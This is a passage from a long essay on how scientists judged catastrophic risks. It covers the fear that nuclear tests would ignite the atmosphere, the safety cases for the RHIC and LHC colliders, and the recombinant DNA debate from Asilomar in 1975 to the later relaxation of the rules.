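Larger explosions tested a different part of the judgment. Wiescher and Langanke say the fear of a chain reaction lasted throughout the weapons programme and grew with underwater tests and bombs of around 20 megatons. The 1961 Soviet test released about 2,500 times as much energy as Trinity and did not ignite the air. Survivor bias weakens this evidence, but even these bombs left the air far too cool for nitrogen to fuse at any appreciable rate.

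Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 analysis did not consider how neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen-14 into carbon-14. Nuclear tests made enough carbon-14 to double its concentration in the atmosphere in the 1960s. The omission did not affect the safety conclusion, because the reaction releases only about 0.6 MeV and uses up a neutron without producing another. Still, three very good physicists examined nitrogen closely and left out a reaction that changed the composition of the air worldwide.

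The question came up again in November 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Citing Buck's interview, he described a chain reaction that would burn the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans. He mainly asked for someone to rerun the calculation on a modern computer. Bethe replied the next year that there was "no chance whatever" of such a reaction. He agreed with Dudley that there must be no nuclear war, but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good ones for avoiding it.

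Livermore scientists then did roughly what Dudley had asked. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, Weaver and Wood (1979) worked out what any atmosphere or ocean would need for nuclear burning to spread through it indefinitely. They considered burning material about as hot as the radiation passing through it, and material much hotter than that radiation. They concluded that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans could sustain such a detonation under any circumstances.

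Weaver and Wood also found a case in which an ocean would burn. It would need about twenty times as much deuterium as the real oceans contain, and an explosion of 20 million megatons, or 400,000 times the Soviet test of 1961, to set it off. That makes the negative result more convincing. If their method had found every hypothetical ocean safe, it would be hard to know whether it could detect a dangerous one.

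### The chance that the argument is wrong

Bethe's "simply impossible" was a conclusion from an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound and P(X|not A) is the chance if it isn't. A safety report can give only P(X|A). The public wants to know P(X).

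Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake. If it does, catastrophe is still unlikely, say another one in a thousand. The two terms are:

- argument sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about 1 in a billion
- argument flawed: 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the report contained a mistake. Another year of work that cut the report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would lower the total by only about 0.1%.

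A claim of impossibility works the same way. It sets P(X|A) to zero, so the second term is the whole risk.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate may be lower in physics, but many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the times they give a drug.

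Mistakes can enter at three levels. A calculation can contain a slip, as when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. A model can leave out something important even though the theory behind it is fine. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, American designers missed a reaction in the lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. The theory itself can also be wrong or incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which helps keep it hot.

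When a risk is estimated at one in a billion, allowing for error nearly always raises the estimate, because the true risk can't be much lower but could be much higher. For ordinary risks, a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high as too low.

Another worry is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it looks just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. That seems right, but it depends heavily on judging what is plausible. Teller's question about the air deserved an answer because he had named a real reaction that releases energy.

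A more practical response is to shrink the second term, either by finding a separate argument for the same conclusion or by showing that the margin is so large that most mistakes wouldn't matter. The table keeps the report's one-in-a-billion estimate and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw in each argument.

| Case | Chance that every argument fails | Chance of catastrophe if they do | Total risk |
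|---|---|---|---|
| One argument | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Two independent arguments | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in a billion |
| Two arguments that share a tenth of their flaws | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| One argument with a very large margin | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

A second safety argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If even a tenth of the mistakes that would invalidate one would also invalidate the other, most of the benefit disappears. Two teams that learned the same physics and use the same data are not fully independent, however carefully they work.

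The ignition judgment does well on both counts. The energy balance depended on the cross section of nitrogen, while the argument from bomb size depended mostly on how much air a bomb would have to heat. A mistake about nitrogen would not have made the Trinity bomb more powerful, and the bomb fell short of the energy needed for ignition by a factor of more than a million. So even if the wartime argument was flawed, the atmosphere would probably not have ignited. The argument did overlook the carbon-14 reaction, and the atmosphere stayed intact.

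No one can yet put a reliable number on the risk of ignition. Suppose the argument in July 1945 had a 1% chance of a serious flaw. For the risk to be below Compton's supposed limit of three in a million, the chance of ignition given a flaw would have to be less than 3 in 10,000. It probably was, given the margins, but no physicist at the time is known to have estimated it.

### Particle colliders and the same problem

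Physicists faced a similar question when they built two large particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva. Both smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might destroy the Earth in one of three ways:

- It might tip empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light.
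- It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself.
- It might create a tiny black hole that swallows the planet.

The ignition argument could rely on well-tested physics, but the feared collider disasters involved physics that nobody had confirmed, so the main defence relied on evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many of them with more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions were dangerous, the Moon and the stars should not still exist. Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied this argument to the stability of empty space in 1983. The official history of Los Alamos had suggested a similar argument in 1947, when it said that the general stability of matter in the universe counted against a runaway reaction.

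The argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know the correct theory, but it had to be corrected in several ways, one of which involved speed. When a cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, whatever they create flies onwards at great speed and may pass through the Earth, whereas two beams that collide head-on in a machine can leave something nearly stationary, with plenty of time to do damage.

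A 1999 analysis central to RHIC's safety case dealt with this by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets these collisions made, new stars would absorb them, and the stars would then explode. Based on the number of exploding stars observed, the analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this reasoning. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

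In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored survivor bias. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. The reassuring conclusion stood, but until then RHIC had operated on an argument with a gap that the people who wrote it had not noticed.

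### Black holes at the LHC

Concern about the LHC centred on microscopic black holes, which it could produce if some theories with extra dimensions of space are right. Physicists expected these black holes to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this. Giddings and Mangano therefore asked what would happen if the black holes were stable, in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008).

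Whether a black hole would stop inside the Earth or Sun depends on its electric charge. A charged black hole loses energy as it passes through matter, like other charged particles. The Earth would stop one with a mass of up to about 7 TeV (trillion electronvolts, used here as a unit of mass), and the Sun would stop much heavier ones. Cosmic rays would have made many of these black holes over billions of years, so the survival of the Earth and Sun is good evidence that such black holes are harmless.

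A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity. It would hit something about once while crossing the Earth, and even the Sun could not stop it. The simple cosmic-ray argument fails for neutral black holes because those produced by cosmic-ray collisions would escape, while some of those produced at the LHC might stay.

Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap neutral black holes, and asked how fast a trapped black hole would grow. In the theories they studied, gravity is unusually strong at short distances and returns to normal beyond some crossover distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to consume the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed dense stars known to be at least a billion years old. The two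 ranges together cover every possible crossover distance, so none leaves the Earth in danger.

Physicists assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside stars. The evidence from stars also avoids most survivor bias, because if black holes were destroying white dwarfs elsewhere in the galaxy, people on Earth would still be alive to notice that old white dwarfs were missing.

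The safety case for the LHC therefore has three layers. First, black holes should evaporate. Second, if they don't, they should keep their charge and stop inside the Earth or Sun, because the process that would neutralise them rests on much the same quantum principles as evaporation. Third, even if they are stable and neutral, the survival of the old dense stars shows that they grow too slowly to matter. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each layer covers some of the ways the previous one could fail. However, the first two layers are not fully independent, since both depend on the same quantum theory, and the third adds the most to the case.

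Ord and colleagues still did not think that the report should settle the question. The end of the world would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, the chance that the report's argument was flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a value that low.

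Their limit of 1,000 deaths was only an illustration, and 0.15% may be easier to defend than they suggest. Even if the safety case were flawed, the LHC could create a black hole only if space had extra dimensions of a suitable kind and the collider had enough energy to exploit them. But they are right that such reasons have to be stated and weighed, and a very small probability from the main argument can't replace them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Nobody could be that confident that an argument contains no mistake, so the figure is almost no guide to the total risk.

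RHIC began colliding particles in 2000 and the LHC in 2009, and neither has caused any of the feared disasters. This record is weak evidence against a catastrophe that would kill everyone at once, because of survivor bias. It is also weak evidence against a black hole that would take thousands of years to grow. Searches of the LHC's data are more informative. They have found no sign of microscopic black holes, which makes the theories that predicted them at these energies less plausible.

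The judgment also applies only up to the energies that were analyzed. When physicists proposed a 100 TeV collider, with about seven times the LHC's design energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) reanalyzed the problem in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*. They recalculated how many black holes the machine could make and how many the Earth would trap, and added astrophysical sources missing from earlier work. They could rule out stable charged black holes, but for neutral ones the answer again depended on what white dwarfs and neutron stars would have survived.

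## What showed that recombinant DNA research was safer than feared?

Biologists could test their fears directly, by feeding the suspect bacteria to volunteers and injecting them into mice. By about 1980, these tests and some unexpected findings about how genes work had convinced most specialists that the usual laboratory bacterium would not start an epidemic, even if it carried foreign genes. Most of the evidence came from one weak strain of one species, so the judgment may not apply to other bacteria.

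### How a gut bacterium could spread a foreign gene

To copy a gene in 1974, a researcher usually joined it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*. The bacteria copied the plasmid as they multiplied. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut, where it can pass DNA to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) warned that new DNA might spread this way among people, animals and plants, with unpredictable effects.

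For a laboratory accident to become an epidemic, five things had to happen:

1. The bacteria escape, most likely inside a laboratory worker.
2. They settle in the gut, or hand the plasmid to bacteria that already live there.
3. The foreign gene works in its new host, or gets into the person's own cells.
4. Its product does harm.
5. The bacteria spread to other people.

Bacteria could easily escape from recombinant DNA labs. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes researchers sucking cultures into pipettes with only a cotton plug between the culture and their mouths, and centrifuges that gave off a mist of *E. coli*. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes the microbiologist Norton Zinder, who said that most of the researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and didn't know the usual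 procedures for avoiding infection.

People feared that a gene from a tumour virus might cause cancer, that a toxin gene might make a harmless gut bacterium poisonous, and that a resistance gene might reach a dangerous microbe and leave doctors without a drug to treat it. They also worried about gut bacteria that could digest cellulose, and about bacteria making animal proteins that would provoke an immune reaction.

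If steps 2 to 5 each had a 1-in-100 chance of happening and were independent, one escape in 100 million would lead to an epidemic. But the steps were not independent, because a gene that helped the bacteria settle in one person's gut would help them settle in the next person's. And in 1974 nobody could reliably estimate any of these chances.

### The experiment that started the argument

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His student Janet Mertz was interested in putting SV40 genes into *E. coli*. She described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, phoned Berg to object. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and made human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Pollack called the situation "a pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted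 other scientists and postponed putting the virus's genes into bacteria.

Several million people had already been exposed to SV40 by accident, because it had contaminated early polio vaccine. Scientists who reviewed the evidence at a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar in January 1973 found no sign of a change in cancer rates among these people, but knew a fuller study was needed. The finding was somewhat reassuring about the virus, but it didn't show what the virus's genes would do in a bacterium that kept copying them.

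At that meeting, a speaker from Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small loss if the research led to progress against cancer. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily be people who had no part in the research.

The technique then became much easier. Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco had found an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA cut in the same way. When Boyer described some results at a meeting in June 1973, another scientist exclaimed, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

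In July 1974, Berg and colleagues published their letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance or toxin genes, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also asked for caution with animal DNA in general, because it often contains sequences like those of tumour viruses. They wrote that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, who had the most to lose from a delay, also signed.

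### What Asilomar decided

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how the pause should end, and they disagreed sharply. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked members of one expert panel whether they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause lifted without the detailed restrictions the panel proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

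Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed the work could be done with no hazard at all. He also promoted biological containment, the use of deliberately weakened bacteria and plasmids, which would let research restart without relying on every scientist to work carefully. On the last morning the participants agreed overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards. Only four or five people, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, voted against the organisers' full statement.

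The published version is Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They did not say that the research was safe. They said that most of it should go ahead with containment matched to the estimated risk, that estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and that the rules should change as people learned more. They matched experiments to precautions roughly like this:

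| Source of the DNA | Minimum precautions |
|---|---|
| Bacteria that already exchange genes | Minimal: ordinary good practice, no eating or smoking |
| Bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Low: no mouth pipetting, cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Frogs, insects and other cold-blooded animals | Low, with the safest host available |
| Mammals, birds and animal viruses | Moderate: restricted rooms under negative air pressure, and a weakened host |
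| Highly dangerous microbes, or toxin genes | Not to be done yet |

They also postponed growing more than ten litres of any culture whose products might harm people, animals or plants. A fourth level of containment, with airlocks and showers, was for work that might create a serious hazard.

The ranking was based on plausible guesses. Mammal DNA ranked as riskier than frog DNA because it seemed more likely to contain viruses that infect humans, but nobody had shown that such DNA was dangerous in a bacterium. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that future research might show many of the hazards to be less serious or less likely than they suspected.

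### The 1976 guidelines and the dispute in Cambridge

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in the summer of 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the two scales used in the guidelines. One scale, physical containment, had four levels. P1 was standard microbiological practice, and P2 added a few precautions such as avoiding aerosols. P3 required negative air pressure in the laboratory, and P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out.

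Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 meant a version altered so that only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, scientists also had to confirm that survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals. A researcher cloning random pieces of monkey or human DNA needed either P3 physical containment with EK3, or P4 with EK2.

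A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so a spilled litre would contain a trillion. If one in 100 million survived, about 10,000 would remain. That is a very good reduction, but enough bacteria would survive that nobody treated the weakened host as a substitute for careful work, and the ten-litre limit made sense.

The best-known EK2 strain was chi-1776, which Roy Curtiss and his team built at the University of Alabama and named for the American bicentennial. It could not make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall, so it burst if it grew without an outside supply. It also needed a supply of thymine to copy its DNA, and it died in bile salts, which are plentiful in the gut. Mutation might reverse one of these defects, but it was very unlikely to reverse all of them at once.

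Biological containment was not quite as strong as its designers thought. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the weakened hosts were less crippled than people had believed. Anyone who credits the rules with preventing an epidemic has to account for this.

Public concern continued despite the guidelines. In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked for a halt to work at the P3 and P4 levels. It then set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards, and the council made this law in February 1977.

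None of the federal bills proposed in the 1970s became law, but Cambridge passed an ordinance and other places followed. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to say that none of the proposed local controls became law. The Cambridge episode is useful, if narrow, evidence because a group of residents with no careers in the field heard both sides and reached roughly the same conclusion as the scientists, although they had to rely on scientists for most of their facts.

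### Could K-12 live in people, or become dangerous?

Much of the early evidence concerned step 2, settling in the gut. Anderson and William Smith, another British bacteriologist, presented results at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 posed little risk of passing plasmids to other gut bacteria, and both published in *Nature* that year. Volunteers swallowed large doses of K-12, and the researchers looked for it in the volunteers' stools. The strain disappeared within days, and plasmids moved to the volunteers' own bacteria rarely, if at all.

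K-12 had spent about fifty years in laboratories, where it never had to compete with other gut bacteria, and had lost the long sugar chains that cover the surface of many wild *E. coli*. Such a strain competes poorly in a crowded gut, and carrying an extra plasmid generally slows its growth further. The feeding studies were limited because most of the volunteers' gut bacteria were intact. An antibiotic can kill competing bacteria, which would give a strain carrying a resistance gene a much better chance of staying in the gut.

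In June 1977 about fifty scientists, many of them experts in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider step 2 together with steps 4 and 5. They reviewed deliberate attempts to make K-12 dangerous, in which researchers had used ordinary genetic methods to give it genes known to help other bacteria cause disease. None of these strains had become a full pathogen. To cause an epidemic of gut disease, a bacterium has to survive the stomach, attach to the gut wall, compete with the bacteria already there, cause damage and leave the body in large enough numbers to infect someone else. K-12 lacks most of the traits this requires, so adding one does very little.

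This was stronger evidence than the feeding studies because the researchers were trying to produce the feared result. If a skilled bacteriologist cannot make K-12 dangerous by adding genes chosen for that purpose, a random piece of frog DNA is very unlikely to do it.

Curtiss changed his mind around the same time. In 1974 he had answered the Berg letter with a 16-page memorandum arguing for even tighter restrictions. In April 1977, after working on chi-1776, he told the NIH that he saw essentially no danger to people from putting foreign DNA into the approved K-12 strains, provided researchers followed sensible practice. Some signatories of the Berg letter had come to similar views by then.

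Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University, who chaired the Falmouth meeting, wrote to the NIH that the danger of K-12 becoming an epidemic pathogen had been overstated. Some participants complained that his letter left out their reservations. They agreed that K-12 itself was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, but not that it would never pass a plasmid to a healthier wild strain. A gene could also harm one laboratory worker without spreading to anyone else. The meeting therefore gave stronger evidence that K-12 itself would not cause an epidemic than that the other risks were small.

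Some of this reasoning was available in 1975. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, notes that a working group's report to the Asilomar conference already included calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become a pathogen. The debate moved too quickly for people to absorb these calculations.

### The polyoma experiments

The 1974 letter had asked the NIH to set up experiments to measure the hazards. The most direct test took almost five years, partly because the rules made it difficult. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, led the work in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in hamsters. This made polyoma in mice a good test of whether a tumour virus's genes could escape from a gut bacterium and infect an animal.

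Researchers first needed to know how infectious polyoma virus DNA was by itself. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA infected mice, but 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficiently than the complete virus. The mean infective dose was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram, which is roughly 20 million to 200 million molecules, since polyoma DNA is about 5,300 base pairs long. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times the infective dose by injection, did not become infected.

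The same team reported the main tests in *Science* in March 1979. They put polyoma DNA into plasmids and into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and grew these in weakened *E. coli*. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect mice that swallowed them or were injected with them.

Phage particles and purified DNA with two copies of the polyoma genome joined head to tail could infect mice by injection, though far less readily than the virus itself. The second copy mattered because polyoma's DNA is normally a ring, which a researcher has to cut open to insert it into a plasmid or phage, and a single copy cannot easily become a clean ring again. With two copies in a row, a mouse cell can recombine the matching sequences and release a complete viral ring.

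Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in *Nature* that the positive results deserved more attention, since they showed that recombinant DNA could carry a virus's genes into an animal by a new route. They also pointed out that tests of one virus could not settle every risk. They were right on both counts, but the relevant comparison for a laboratory worker was with handling polyoma itself, which scientists did every day under much lighter rules. Every recombinant preparation was much less infectious than the natural virus, and the team found no infection by mouth, the route that had worried Pollack.

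The infections also make the negative results more convincing because they show that the test could detect the danger, much as the hypothetical burning ocean did for Weaver and Wood's calculations.

### Animal genes in bacteria, and genes that move in nature

The next discovery affected step 3, whether a foreign gene would work at all. In 1977 teams led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts, both of whom had been at Asilomar, found that genes in animal cells and their viruses contain interruptions. Berg and Singer explain that a cell must edit these out before it can use the genetic message. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this for animal genes. Most random fragments of animal DNA would therefore produce no useful protein in a bacterium, which made cloning random mammalian DNA much less alarming than it had seemed in 1975.

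This protects against accidents much better than against deliberate engineering. A researcher can supply a copy of a gene without its interruptions, along with the signals that make a bacterium read it. Companies make human insulin in *E. coli* this way.

Another argument was that if gut bacteria had been picking up DNA from dead human cells for millions of years, most of the combinations that biologists feared had probably already occurred without causing harm. Like the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of colliders, this depends on whether the natural events are similar enough to the artificial ones. Annie Chang and Stanley Cohen reported in 1977 that *E. coli* could cut and join pieces of foreign DNA inside living cells, using the same enzyme that biologists used in a test tube. Critics replied that the bacteria had been treated in ways that would not occur in a gut, so the experiment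 showed that such exchange was possible but not that it was common.

Better evidence came from plants in the same year, when Mary-Dell Chilton and her colleagues showed that a soil bacterium, *Agrobacterium*, causes tumours by inserting some of its own DNA into plant cells. Genes could cross between very different forms of life, so the barrier some people wanted to protect was not absolute.

Natural gene exchange can still be harmful. Antibiotic resistance spreads between bacteria this way and kills a great many people. The fact that genes move between species naturally is good evidence that moving them isn't dangerous in itself, but each combination of gene and host still needs its own assessment.

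### Relaxing the rules, 1978 to 1982

The NIH first relaxed the rules substantially in December 1978, when it exempted many experiments and lowered the containment required for most of the others. In January 1980 it moved most work with E. coli K-12 to P1, the lowest containment level. In 1981 it exempted most experiments with K-12 and with baker's yeast. In 1982 it decided against making the guidelines voluntary but replaced most of the prohibitions with case-by-case review.

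As the rules loosened, the number of experiments and the volumes of bacteria grew enormously. American regulators approved human insulin from *E. coli* in 1982, and manufacturers grew the bacteria in tanks of thousands of litres, far above the 1975 limit of ten litres. If K-12 with a foreign gene had a substantial chance of causing disease, somebody should have seen cases among laboratory workers or factory staff.

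Microbes did escape from laboratories in this period. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox after catching it in a University of Birmingham building that housed a smallpox laboratory. A dangerous organism could therefore escape from a laboratory with special precautions, and the escape could become apparent within weeks. Recombinant K-12 was in far more laboratories, under looser rules, and nothing comparable happened, so it is hard to attribute the safe record to good containment alone.

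The record is less informative about slow or scattered harms, such as a slightly higher risk of cancer among a few hundred laboratory workers over thirty years. The reasons to doubt such harms come from the experiments on K-12 and polyoma.

### Did the experts judge their own case?

In 1995, the safe record of recombinant DNA research led Berg and Singer to side with those who had seen no risk. Critics of Asilomar mostly do not dispute that record, but they object to how a small group of scientists chose which dangers counted, who could discuss them and when to stop worrying.

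The scientists had a stake in the outcome. The strictest rules would have closed their laboratories, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg drew up the final invitation list for Asilomar. On the third evening, lawyers told the participants about their legal liability and suggested that even the secretary of labor might end up in charge of the rules. Fredrickson says this made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves. The NIH later wrote the safety rules for research that it was also funding and promoting.

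The activist group Science for the People argued in an open letter to the meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely and that the public should take part. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. According to Peterson, radical and reformist scientists of the time agreed that open public debate was needed but disagreed about who should decide. The reformists thought scientists should lead because they understood the risks, while the radicals wanted the public to help choose which research went ahead.

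Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy who had served on the Cambridge review board, argued that the conference's agenda was too narrow. In a passage Grace quotes, he wrote that participants had assessed the experiments they wanted to do and had ignored commercial uses and misuse outside universities. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans.

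Berg and Singer replied that the omissions were deliberate because time was short and the ethical questions concerned uses that were still speculative. That is a fair answer about human genetic engineering, which was decades away, but a weaker one about weapons. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, and their government had already begun a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering, among other things to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. A conference on laboratory safety could not have stopped the programme, but the programme shows that misuse was not a remote possibility in 1975.

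In *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?* (1986), the historian of science Susan Wright challenged the later consensus. She studied the meetings of 1976 to 1978, including the one at Falmouth, and argued that participants had concentrated on epidemics because that danger was the easiest to dismiss. Supporters of the research then presented the finding about epidemics to Congress and the public as if it ruled out every serious hazard. At the time, Congress was considering several bills to regulate the work, biologists were lobbying against them, and American scientists feared losing ground to Europe.

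Wright's account fits the complaints about Gorbach's letter and helps explain when the rules changed. The NIH first relaxed the rules substantially in December 1978, three months before the main polyoma results appeared, so those results cannot have been the published basis for the change. Political pressure almost certainly affected the timing.

But pressure on the experts does not make their conclusion false. The same scientists had raised the alarm in 1974, even though doing so held back their own work somewhat. The tests on Anderson's volunteers and Rowe and Martin's mice could have produced unwelcome results, and in a few of the mice they did. Most importantly, if the critics were right, the rules were relaxed too early, and the following decades should have produced some of the harm that the experts dismissed.

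### Correct assurance, unnecessary alarm or useful precaution?

The scientists at Asilomar judged that most of the work could go ahead under containment without serious harm, though they did not assure anyone that it was safe. No serious harm appeared, so their judgment held up. But their estimates of the danger were much too high, at least for E. coli K-12.

The sceptics' bolder claim, that the usual experiments needed no special containment, has held up better. Some sceptics had better reasons than others. Anderson had spent years studying gut bacteria and had fed K-12 to people. Watson reversed his position within months, and Singer reasonably asked what had changed.

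In hindsight it is fair to call Asilomar an unnecessary alarm, but the people there could not have known that. Fredrickson argues that anyone judging the conference should ignore both the hazards that failed to appear and the benefits that followed. In early 1975 the feeding studies were new, nobody had tested a tumour virus in bacteria, and nobody knew about the interruptions in animal genes. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic that would kill a million people would have meant 1,000 expected deaths. It was reasonable to pause for about seven months to reduce that risk.

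The case for strict rules weakened with each result. It was still good in the summer of 1976, when the guidelines came out. By the end of 1977, after the Falmouth meeting and the discovery of interrupted genes, it was hard to justify requiring special laboratories for most work with K-12, but the rules stayed in force for another year. The delay probably did modest harm, though some scientists had to wait for a P3 laboratory.

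Asilomar improved laboratory habits, but there is little reason to think it prevented an epidemic. Grace reports that Berg and the geneticist George Church count better physical safety among its most important results. It also led to rules that the NIH could relax without a new law, and let the public see scientists take a danger seriously.

It is much less clear whether the precautions would have been enough against a real danger. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month until better procedures halve the rate. That would halve the harm if each escape gave people a stomach ache, but if the first escape would end civilisation, it would only delay the end by about a month. She also doubts that the scientists would have stopped a large part of their field over a moderate but unproven risk, because most badly wanted to continue and many thought nobody should restrict science.

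### What the judgment did not cover

The evidence from the 1970s applies best to ordinary genes in a weakened strain of *E. coli*. It has little bearing on adding genes to microbes that are already dangerous, which is why the scientists at Asilomar put off most experiments of that kind. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had inserted a gene for an immune-system protein into mousepox virus, hoping to make a contraceptive for mice. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but the experiment showed that a single added gene could unexpectedly make a virus much deadlier.

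The judgment also did not cover deliberate release. Containment is impractical for a crop that farmers have to plant in fields, so regulators assessed modified crops separately.

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the agenda, along with artificial intelligence and the release of modified organisms, and invited many people from outside biology. They were answering some of Krimsky's criticisms, although attendance was still by invitation.

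Another subject was mirror life. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, argued in *Science* that mirror bacteria should not be created unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They thought making one was probably at least a decade away.

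They feared that immune systems would struggle to recognise a mirror bacterium, because many of the molecules that detect and destroy microbes must match the shape of their targets. The phages that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with very little to stop it. Some biologists consider the threat remote, partly because a mirror cell could not digest most of the food that ordinary bacteria use. The group replied that such a cell could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol.

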